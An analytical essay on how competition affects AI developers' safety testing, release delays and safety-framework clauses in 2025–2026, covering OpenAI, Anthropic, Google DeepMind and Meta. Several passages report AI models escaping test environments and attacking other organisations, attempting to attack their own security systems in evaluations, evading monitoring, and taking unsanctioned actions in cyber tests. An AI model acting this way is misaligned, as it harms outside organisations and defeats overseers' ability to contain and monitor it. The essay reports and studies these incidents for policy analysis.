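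The evaluation group METR has written that it received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released that model in February 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reported METR's statement that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time, with only simple software around the model, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. If testers don't have time to bring out a model's full abilities, the developer may underestimate how dangerous it is and choose safeguards that are too weak.

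OpenAI defended its testing mainly by pointing to automation. On 15 April 2025, four days after Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed the Financial Times story, OpenAI published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). In it, the company argued that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so tests had to become faster too. It said it had built a growing set of automated evaluations that could keep up, and that experts still carried out "deep dives" to check that those evaluations measured the right things.

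This is a reasonable argument for small updates. A model that differs little from its predecessor needs fewer new tests, and a computer can put thousands of standard questions to it quickly. The argument is much less convincing for a model with new abilities, because an automated test can only look for problems that somebody has anticipated. Fine-tuning with specialised data and outside experts takes longer, and OpenAI had reportedly not done this on its newest models. The comparison between GPT-4's six months and o3's few days may also exaggerate the change, because the two periods may not cover the same tasks.

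Accounts from several insiders and METR's own statements make it fairly clear that testers had less time, but the evidence that competition was the reason is weaker. Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, but that is a general pressure, and no particular launch explains o3's schedule. OpenAI's own explanation doesn't rule out competition, because automation may explain how the company could release models more often but not why it wanted to.

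### The "code red" of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to excellent reviews. On 1 December Sam Altman declared a code red in a memo to OpenAI's staff, saying it was a critical time for ChatGPT. He moved people and computing power to the chatbot and postponed other work. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, say that OpenAI delayed advertising, a larger shopping service and, to a lesser extent, AI agents, and planned to keep these changes in place for eight weeks. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, add the Sora video generator to the list of delayed projects.

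Altman told an interviewer that it was good to be paranoid and act quickly when a competitive threat emerged, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had declared an earlier code red over the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Altman expected one or two a year for a long time. Because he made the decision, his account is strong evidence that a rival's launch changed OpenAI's plans. But most of the changes on record are delays. OpenAI postponed several products in response to Gemini 3 because it didn't have the staff or computing power to speed up everything at once.

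It is less clear whether Gemini 3 also brought GPT-5.2 forward. OpenAI released that model on 11 December, about three weeks after Google's launch. The timing looks hurried: by 9to5Mac's dates, GPT-5.2 came only 29 days after GPT-5.1, which had come 97 days after GPT-5. The site also passed on reports that the code red would bring the next model forward, and that people familiar with OpenAI's plans saw it as a first response to Gemini 3.

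OpenAI's executives publicly rejected this. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, said that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, 2025). Executives also told reporters that OpenAI had worked on the model for many months and was developing several releases at once (Axios, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*, 2025). Selected customers had been trying GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so it must have been largely complete before Altman's memo.

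That rules out the idea that OpenAI built GPT-5.2 in response to Google, but OpenAI may have had a finished model in reserve and launched it earlier than planned. The three-week gap doesn't help settle this, since if 40 other models were released at random times each year, about 91% of launches would come within three weeks after another release. The case for an earlier date is weak because it depends on second-hand reports from unnamed sources, against a named executive's denial.

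The evidence that OpenAI shortened testing is even weaker. Simo said OpenAI only releases models when it is confident staff have followed the safety protocols, and neither the memo nor the reported changes to product plans included a cut in testing. A code red could conceivably draw staff away from safety work, but separate evidence would be needed to show that it did.

Altman later said that Gemini 3 had affected ChatGPT less than OpenAI had feared, according to Windows Central. In the economic models, a developer's choice depends on what it believes a rival will do. Here, OpenAI rearranged two months of work because of a belief that was partly mistaken.

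### Has the haste caused harm?

The evidence on Bard and GPT-4o doesn't show that haste caused an injury. That would require evidence that a developer skipped or shortened a check that would probably have prevented it. Bard gave people wrong answers, but so did competing chatbots released under less pressure. Kahn notes that by December 2025 OpenAI faced several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides, and a new one over a murder-suicide in Connecticut. Even if the claimants are right about ChatGPT, that wouldn't show that rushed testing led to the harm. The evaluations that OpenAI squeezed into a week in May 2024 were meant to detect catastrophic risks, so another month of them might have revealed little about how the model responds to a distressed person.

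A case from 2026 comes much closer. Two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to warn that the company was not protecting its models adequately, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). They were particularly worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to Business Standard's reprint under the same title (2026). Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI models escaped from their test environments and attacked other organisations. OpenAI says that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

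In this case, actual harm occurred during the activity the employees had warned about, and executives had given the release schedule as their reason for continuing. This is better evidence against haste than the earlier cases provide, though it would be stronger with proof that better monitoring would have stopped the attacks. The connection to competition is much less certain, because a release schedule can come from investors, customers or a manager's optimism as well as from a rival.

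The harm also occurred before any release, so a public launch date can endanger outsiders while a model is still inside the company. Most of the theory overlooks this risk because it treats release as the start of the danger. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training on its latest models in response to the incident, so it is unclear whether the hurry saved the company any time.

Staff concern has since spread beyond one company. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who think the gap between AI's power and people's control over it is widening dangerously fast. Some accuse their managers of putting the technology race ahead of safety, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026). Accounts from so many insiders are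 good evidence of the mood at both companies. But their concerns are about models that neither company has released, so it is too early to count this as a case of a rival bringing a launch forward.

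## When have developers held a model back while rivals were close?

OpenAI compressed its testing of GPT-4o into about a week in 2024. Two years later it delayed a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, for several weeks while Anthropic was already selling a competitor. That delay is hard to explain as part of a simple race, because in the prisoner's dilemma a developer that waits alone gets the worst outcome. Three other cases of models being held back are also hard to explain this way: OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, Anthropic's first Claude model in 2022 and Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026.

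### GPT-2 and the first Claude

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it first published only a small version with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model came out on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

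OpenAI used part of that time to check whether the larger versions were more dangerous. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size. By November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI had described how it built GPT-2 in a paper and acknowledged from the start that other researchers could reproduce the work. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. Hugging Face, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, also adopted staged releases. But on 22 August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model the same size as the full GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Anyone could then download a substitute, but OpenAI held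 back its own version for another 75 days.

GPT-2 is a weak test of the race account because OpenAI had no product to sell in early 2019 and so lost little by waiting. Anthropic gave up more in 2022. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it wanted to avoid speeding up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models was now smaller.

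Anthropic's own later statement is the only evidence for this decision, and outsiders can't check how good the 2022 version of Claude was. But Anthropic gave a competitor's progress as its reason for ending the restriction, which companies rarely do. The case shows that a developer may hold a model back while it has a lead, and suggests that it will stop doing so once the lead is gone.

### Who got Mythos, and on what terms

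Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, along with a programme for using it to secure important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Google, which is also one of Anthropic's main competitors. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

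The model had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers didn't know about, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long, and it wanted defenders to fix as much as possible first. Rivals' progress was therefore one reason for the restriction.

OpenAI followed with a restricted model of its own. FoxxeLabs' *OpenAI's Cybersecurity-Focused GPT-5.4-Cyber Model Marks Strategic Shift in Capability-Gating* (2026) dates the announcement of GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI designed for security professionals, to mid-April. Liyanage's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to 16 Countries* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, by early June. The week between the two companies' announcements is too short to develop a model, so OpenAI had probably planned GPT-5.4-Cyber before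 it saw Anthropic's terms. Both sources are minor websites, and neither offers evidence of what OpenAI's managers were thinking.

Anthropic then widened access, adding 150 organisations on 2 June for a total of about 200 (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026). A week later it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. From launch, cybersecurity and biology questions were diverted to an older model, Opus 4.8 (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Approved organisations got the less restricted Mythos 5.

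The public therefore waited nine weeks for most of a Mythos-class model's capabilities. Its hacking skills stayed restricted for much longer. In October Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three tiers of access for security professionals, who still had to apply.

### Why OpenAI slowed Astra

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models on research machines for work that let them execute code or reach the internet, until it had secured each kind of work. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it meant to release for two weeks.

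Astra had played no part in the break-in, but it soon raised a separate concern. On the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, gives two ways for a model to reach that level:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
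- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI set a low bar for acting. It didn't yet know that Astra had reached the critical level, but because it couldn't rule this out, it paused any internal work on the model that failed to meet stricter security requirements. A company that wanted to keep to its schedule could have waited for firmer results.

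OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, but this didn't affect the launch because the run was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. A spokesperson told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, that the launch slipped because everything had stopped after the Hugging Face incident and the company then took extra time over safety. The spokesperson put the delay at "a certain number of weeks". OpenAI hasn't published the original date, so the exact length of the delay is unknown.

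Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. By then OpenAI believed that Astra met the critical threshold, because it had chained together previously unknown flaws to take control of a computer through a well-defended browser. But the safeguards were also stronger. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models hard or impossible hacking tasks, with a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. For the public launch, OpenAI added monitors that could stop a task.

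These are OpenAI's own tests, and one result got worse. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. In Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said that companies still lacked serious preventative controls. OpenAI used the delay to improve protections it could build in a few weeks, and launched Astra with a harder problem unsolved.

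OpenAI chose to wait even though it had no comfortable lead. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that its releases had fallen behind the pace of its rivals. Astra went on sale at the same price as Fable 5, and Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, called it "clearly OpenAI's Fable competitor". Most likely, OpenAI waited because the break-in had raised the penalty for a careless launch. Another incident, this time with a critical-level model, could have hurt OpenAI far more than losing a few weeks of sales. No internal document confirms that OpenAI's leaders reasoned this way, but this explanation fits the order of events better than either pure racing or a general preference for caution.

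### Anthropic's August report

On 14 August, a week after the Astra warning, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic's position was that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Four days later OpenAI announced its pauses in training, which for once made it look more cautious than Anthropic.

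But the companies were partly assessing different risks. OpenAI had acted on the danger of cyberattacks, which Anthropic left out of its report's main threat models, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). Anthropic's report concentrated on misaligned AI, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons. It also covered events only up to 15 July, although Anthropic cited recent cyber incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment.

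Anthropic's argument also depended on its safeguards running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to Anthropic's admission, in the same report, that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered some of the work contractors did with its models for eleven months. Anthropic thought the resulting risk was low, but it had gone almost a year without noticing that a safeguard was missing. That is a good reason to want a margin of safety beyond the safeguards themselves.

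The contrast with OpenAI then turned out to be smaller than it had looked. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that after its own incidents in July it had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, higher-risk reinforcement learning. Some of those pauses were probably under way when the August report came out. In April the company had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month. That spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features.

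Those measures must have been expensive, and Anthropic took them while it had one of the strongest models in the world. But other companies could hardly reciprocate a slowdown they didn't know about. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped part of their work, but OpenAI seemed to be waiting alone.

The report also described an unreleased "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. This does not clearly count as another case of restraint, because Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic also keeps much of Model 2's competitive value without selling it, since its staff use the model heavily for coding and other work. On a test that asks models to diagnose problems from Anthropic's past work, Model 2 solved 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5.

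### What the cases have in common

| Case | Position against rivals | Paid access while restricted | Recent security incident | Listing planned | Time held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ahead, but easy to copy | No | None comparable | No | Almost nine months |
| First Claude | Ahead, by Anthropic's account | None known | None comparable | No | About a year |
| Mythos Preview | Ahead in finding software flaws | Yes, after free credits | None comparable | Yes | Nine weeks, longer for hacking skills |
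| Astra | Behind on recent releases | No | Hugging Face break-in | Yes | About four weeks from the first warning |

A developer with a large lead loses less by waiting, which helps explain three of the cases but not Astra. The delays have also become much shorter as AI has become a bigger business. Competition may be one reason, but the type of release also matters. OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2's weights once they were released, so it had good reason to wait longer than a company that can add filters to a hosted model and tighten them later.

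Security incidents don't fully explain the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic in August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cyber tests, and that only two involved an OpenAI model. Anthropic still released Fable 5.1 around the time Astra launched. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, an essay on LessWrong, sensibly suggests that Anthropic had probably finished training Fable 5.1 before the pauses, so they wouldn't have affected its release. The pauses may have delayed a later model instead.

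Staff departures may have put more pressure on OpenAI. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had recently left, as had its head of ethics and two other people who had led safety or alignment teams. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would leave without a pause. If Freedman is right, caution can help a developer compete for staff even when it makes competing for customers harder. But nobody has shown that these four people left because of how OpenAI handled safety.

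Both companies were also reportedly preparing to go public at valuations around a trillion dollars, so the listings can't be why one announced a delay and the other defended carrying on. A planned listing means a company would lose more money in a disaster, but it also makes the company more eager to show investors a strong new product.

### Is a restricted release just another product?

Sceptics see Project Glasswing as good business. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* called it Anthropic's "most concrete enterprise moat, and its IPO story", since large organisations that build their security work around one model may find it hard to switch to another. Anthropic expanded the project in June, shortly after confidentially filing for a listing. An analysis from Fudan University reports that observers also linked the listing to Anthropic's call for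 an industry-wide pause.

The prices give this view some support. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* notes that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview cost 2.5 times as much as Fable 5, and so five times as much as Opus 4.8. The same article suggests that Anthropic was short of computing capacity when Fable 5 came out. If capacity was already short in April, Anthropic might have had to ration Mythos Preview anyway, and giving safety as the reason would have made the company look better. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in restricted access. Forlini reports that the company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

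The best reply is that the danger was real and people outside Anthropic could check part of it. The maintainers of OpenBSD and other software patched flaws that the model had found. By June the first partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Simon Willison, an independent developer with no need to promote the programme, thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*). The security expert Alex Stamos described two cases to Platformer in *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In the optimistic case, there is a "huge but finite pool" of flaws to find and fix, so even a few months' head start is valuable. In the pessimistic case, each new model finds kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined, and defenders never catch up.

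The sceptics are probably right that Anthropic benefited from the restriction, but that doesn't make it fake. A developer that can charge selected customers loses less by withholding a model from everyone else, so it is more likely to do so. However, this arrangement protects the public only as long as it benefits the developer.

### After a rival catches up

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model 75 days after the Brown graduates published their version, and Anthropic opened access to Claude 104 days after ChatGPT appeared. Only Anthropic gave the narrower gap as a reason for ending its restriction.

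In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale before any rival had clearly matched it, and OpenAI delayed Astra when Fable 5 had already been on sale for two months. The limits on hacking skills also stayed in place after a strong competitor arrived. A month after Astra's launch, security teams still had to apply for access to Mythos 5.1. These limits may be easier to keep because most customers never need a model that can break into a browser, and those who do face similar restrictions at both companies.

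Open-weight models are a bigger threat to that arrangement. When Hugging Face was dealing with the July break-in, it tried Anthropic's models, which refused to help because the work looked like hacking. Forlini reports that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead.

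## How can a rival's release lower a developer's own safety bar?

An attacker whom Anthropic's models refuse to help can switch to an open-weight model, just as Hugging Face did. A developer in Anthropic's position might decide that its refusals achieve little and relax them. A competitor's release would then have lowered the developer's release threshold, the level of risk or standard of safeguards at which it will release a model. The threshold can fall even if the developer tests for as long as it had planned and launches on schedule, because it may accept a result that it would once have rejected. Several developers have written this possibility into their safety frameworks, so outsiders can study the rules instead of guessing at motives.

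### Marginal and absolute risk

Suppose a model would create a 1% chance per year of a serious biological attack if it were the only one of its kind. That 1% is its absolute risk, the risk it poses regardless of what other developers have done. A second company then builds an equally dangerous model. Most people who would misuse it can already misuse the first one, so the two together create a 1.1% chance. The second model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists, is only 0.1 percentage points.

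A rule that allowed a release only if it added less than 0.5 points would block the first model and allow the second, although the two are equally dangerous. A company that followed the rule would have to wait until a competitor that didn't follow it had released a model, and could then release its own.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for the marginal test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that nobody can tell whether open-weight models need special restrictions without comparing them with what people can already do using web search, closed models and other existing tools. If a library book explains a dangerous procedure as well as a model does, withholding the model has drawbacks but prevents nothing.

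Kapoor and colleagues' method for assessing the risk that open models add has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and reviews existing defences. The analyst then examines the evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects including phishing and biological weapons, and concluded that the research was too limited to establish how much risk open models added.

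The argument is a good guide to whether a particular restriction is worth having, but it rests on a comparison between one class of models and the rest of the world at one point in time. The comparison works differently when every developer uses it as the test for every release, because each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next.

### How small additions accumulate

Take a made-up case in which the risk from all AI models together starts at 1% a year, and every developer follows a rule that a release may add no more than 0.2 points. If each release uses its full allowance, the risk after k releases is

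1% + 0.2k percentage points

Ten releases bring the risk to 3%, three times the starting level, even though each one complies with the rule. An absolute cap of 1.5% on the total risk would have allowed the first two releases, which bring it to 1.2% and then 1.4%, but stopped the third, which would have brought it to 1.6%.

A stricter allowance only slows the drift. At 0.1 points per release, ten releases raise the risk from 1% to 2%. If developers instead let each release increase the existing risk by 20%, the drift is faster, and the risk reaches about 6.2% after ten releases. A fixed baseline would prevent this. If developers always measured from the original 1%, the second 0.2-point release would put the risk 0.4 points above the baseline and fail the test.

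The drift depends on each release adding something new. If ten models all help with the same attack, the later ones may add almost nothing, and it is right to release them under a marginal test. Better defences can also offset some of the added risk. If software fixes removed 0.1 percentage points of risk between releases, the risk after ten releases would be 2% instead of 3%. Drift is therefore more likely when each model can do something its predecessors couldn't than when companies are mostly copying one another.

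If careless companies had already pushed the total risk to 1.6%, an absolute cap would stop a careful developer from releasing a well-protected model that added 0.01 percentage points, while the careless companies carried on. A cap on total risk makes sense only if it binds every company, and a company's own policy can't bind its competitors.

### OpenAI's conditions for weaker safeguards

OpenAI deals with competitors most directly in section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework, in the version dated 15 April 2025. The section covers cases in which another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area of capability. A careless release in biology therefore wouldn't justify weaker protection against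 cyberattacks. OpenAI also has to meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The condition about overall risk is a marginal test, and it is open to the drift described above because OpenAI doesn't define "meaningfully". Requiring public acknowledgement is a better protection because a secret change would breach the policy, but OpenAI set no deadline for the announcement.

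OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer requires less of OpenAI when that developer is less careful. It requires very little when the rival has published its model's weights, because users can then remove most of the protections. In that case, OpenAI's safeguards depend almost entirely on how it judges the overall risk.

OpenAI could now lower its own safety requirements in response to a competitor's conduct, as Fortune (2025) reported, but Fortune described the conditions too loosely. It said OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Under the actual wording, the rival's model must also lack comparable safeguards, and OpenAI would still need safeguards of its own.

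Rivals have a second, less visible influence through Section 4.2, which lists what the Safety Advisory Group considers when deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient: the model's capabilities, the associated risks, the safeguards and their effectiveness, and the "baseline risk from other deployments". To assess the baseline, the group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same capability thresholds, along with public evidence of how those companies protect them. The group could therefore find safeguards sufficient partly because competitors have already released something dangerous. OpenAI wouldn't have to announce this as an adjustment or show that it was still safer than anyone else. It does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, which might include this comparison.

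*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical essay from AI Lab Watch, describes the 2025 version as clearly better than the old one but not much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance. This also matters for the competitor clause, because outsiders would struggle to notice that OpenAI had lowered its requirements if they didn't know how high they were before.

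OpenAI fixed the baseline for deciding how dangerous a model is, but not for deciding how much protection is enough. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help towards a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Later releases by competitors therefore can't make a new OpenAI model look harmless by that measure.

### Staying safer than the worst rival

A developer that promises to remain safer than a careless competitor can still weaken its own safeguards a lot. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, with developer A at 90 and its rival B at 60, and A has promised to stay at least 5 points above B. If B cuts its safeguards to 40, A can keep its promise while lowering its own to 45, and it does.

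If B chose 40 for its own reasons and ignores A, the decline stops there. A has lost half of its safeguards, but there is no ratchet. The outcome is different if B also sets its standard by looking at A. Suppose B is willing to go up to 10 points below A, perhaps because it thinks customers will tolerate that gap.

| Stage | B's safeguards | A's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 90 |
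| B makes its first cut and A follows | 40 | 45 |
| B moves to 10 below A and A follows | 35 | 40 |
| The same again | 30 | 35 |
| The same again | 25 | 30 |

Each round now lowers both developers' safety by 5 points, the difference between the gap B tolerates and the margin A keeps. If B tolerated a gap of only 5 points, neither would make another cut after the first. The decline also couldn't happen if both developers had promised to stay safer than the other, because it requires at least one that accepts being less safe.

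The promise can also raise A's safety bar, but only part of the way back. If B later returned to 60, A would have to rise to 65 to keep its margin. Section 4.3 would not require A to return to 90.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI would help in the defence. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections.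 Anthropic would then also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

The footnote made the exception far easier to use, because competitors with lower standards are much more common than imminent catastrophes. But most people paid more attention to the main promise. As late as May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This implied Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place. Williams and Freund say many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

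Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave a collective-action argument, which runs as follows:

1. The level of catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do.
2. If one of them pauses to build safeguards while others continue without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The company that paused can then no longer do safety research on leading models or help the public in other ways.
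4. The world could therefore end up less safe than if it had carried on.

Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against its models helping with biological and chemical weapons, including filters and access controls. The earlier policy required security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the weights of more advanced models, but the new one only recommends this for the industry. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguard, so the change affects stronger protections that it would otherwise have had to add later.

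Anthropic staff began using Mythos Preview on the day the new policy took effect, but this is weak evidence that the company changed its rules to accommodate the model. A rewrite on this scale must have taken months, and Anthropic later restricted Mythos Preview more tightly than the new policy required.

### What Anthropic still promises

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) contains three commitments that depend on competitors. This version took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest.

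| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| There is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model like Anthropic's | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
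| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that would be part of an acceleration in AI progress to about double the previous rate.

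Even for those models, Anthropic hasn't promised to delay when the race is close and one competitor is careless. Its commitment as leader ends when it loses its lead, and its commitment to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful. A single developer with weak safeguards can therefore free Anthropic from both commitments. This gap is serious because theoretical models treat a close race as especially dangerous.

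Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. According to the policy's version history, version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). But any company is free to pause, and a commitment is useful because it limits what the company can do when pausing is inconvenient.

Uncertainty about competitors also has opposite effects at the two companies. OpenAI must confirm that a competitor lacks comparable safeguards before it can use section 4.3 to lower its own, so its requirements stay in place if it can't find out. Anthropic's commitments to delay don't apply unless it has clear or strong evidence about competitors, and it acknowledges that it will often lack this information. Such evidence is hard to get when companies keep their precautions private, as Anthropic did with its own pauses in the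 summer of 2026.

The commitment to match better safeguards is the most encouraging of the three, because it lets a competitor raise Anthropic's standards. It covers even expensive safeguards, as long as Anthropic wouldn't have to pay more than the competitor does. A possible example is OpenAI's new monitoring system, in which detectors check a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the system needs roughly 20% of the computing power used for the activity being monitored. If Anthropic could build something similar for about the same price, it couldn't use the expense as a reason not to. But Anthropic would first have to agree that OpenAI's system was significantly better than its own.

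### When Anthropic can appeal to marginal risk

Anthropic also has rules for citing competitors to justify a decision. The rules apply when Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, but justifies continuing partly by arguing that its own contribution to that risk is small. Its risk report must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much the comparison influenced the decision, and the benefits of going ahead. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

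If the argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the report. Normally, approval from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy is enough. Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if the marginal risk is limited.

These rules make a marginal argument more visible and harder to approve, but they don't limit how much risk it can justify. Anthropic could follow them for ten releases in a row, explaining each one well in a report to the board, and still add 2 points in steps of 0.2. OpenAI's section 4.3 sets limits, though vague ones, but leaves the decision to the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee. A stronger policy would combine rules like Anthropic's with limits and a fixed baseline. Anthropic already uses a fixed baseline in its definition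 of a dangerous biology model, which it compares with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and the European code

Google DeepMind took a position like Anthropic's a year earlier. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only some developers used them. It added that Google DeepMind's own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. For example, one developer's strong security does little to protect the public if a thief can steal an equivalent model from another company.

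Once several companies reason like this, the greatest danger may be that safety across the industry fails to improve, rather than that it gets worse. Each company would adopt the stronger protection if the others did, but none wants to go first. This is closer to the version of the release game in which trust matters than to a prisoner's dilemma, so good evidence about what competitors are doing could change the outcome.

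Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, reserves its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a natural reading, a model doesn't uniquely enable something that a competitor's model already makes possible. A rival's release could therefore move a new Meta model into a lower category before anyone discussed safeguards. OpenAI says Meta's framework helped inform its criteria for choosing which risks to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", but OpenAI suggested judging this against the tools of 2021, which largely removes the problem because rivals' newer models don't change that baseline.

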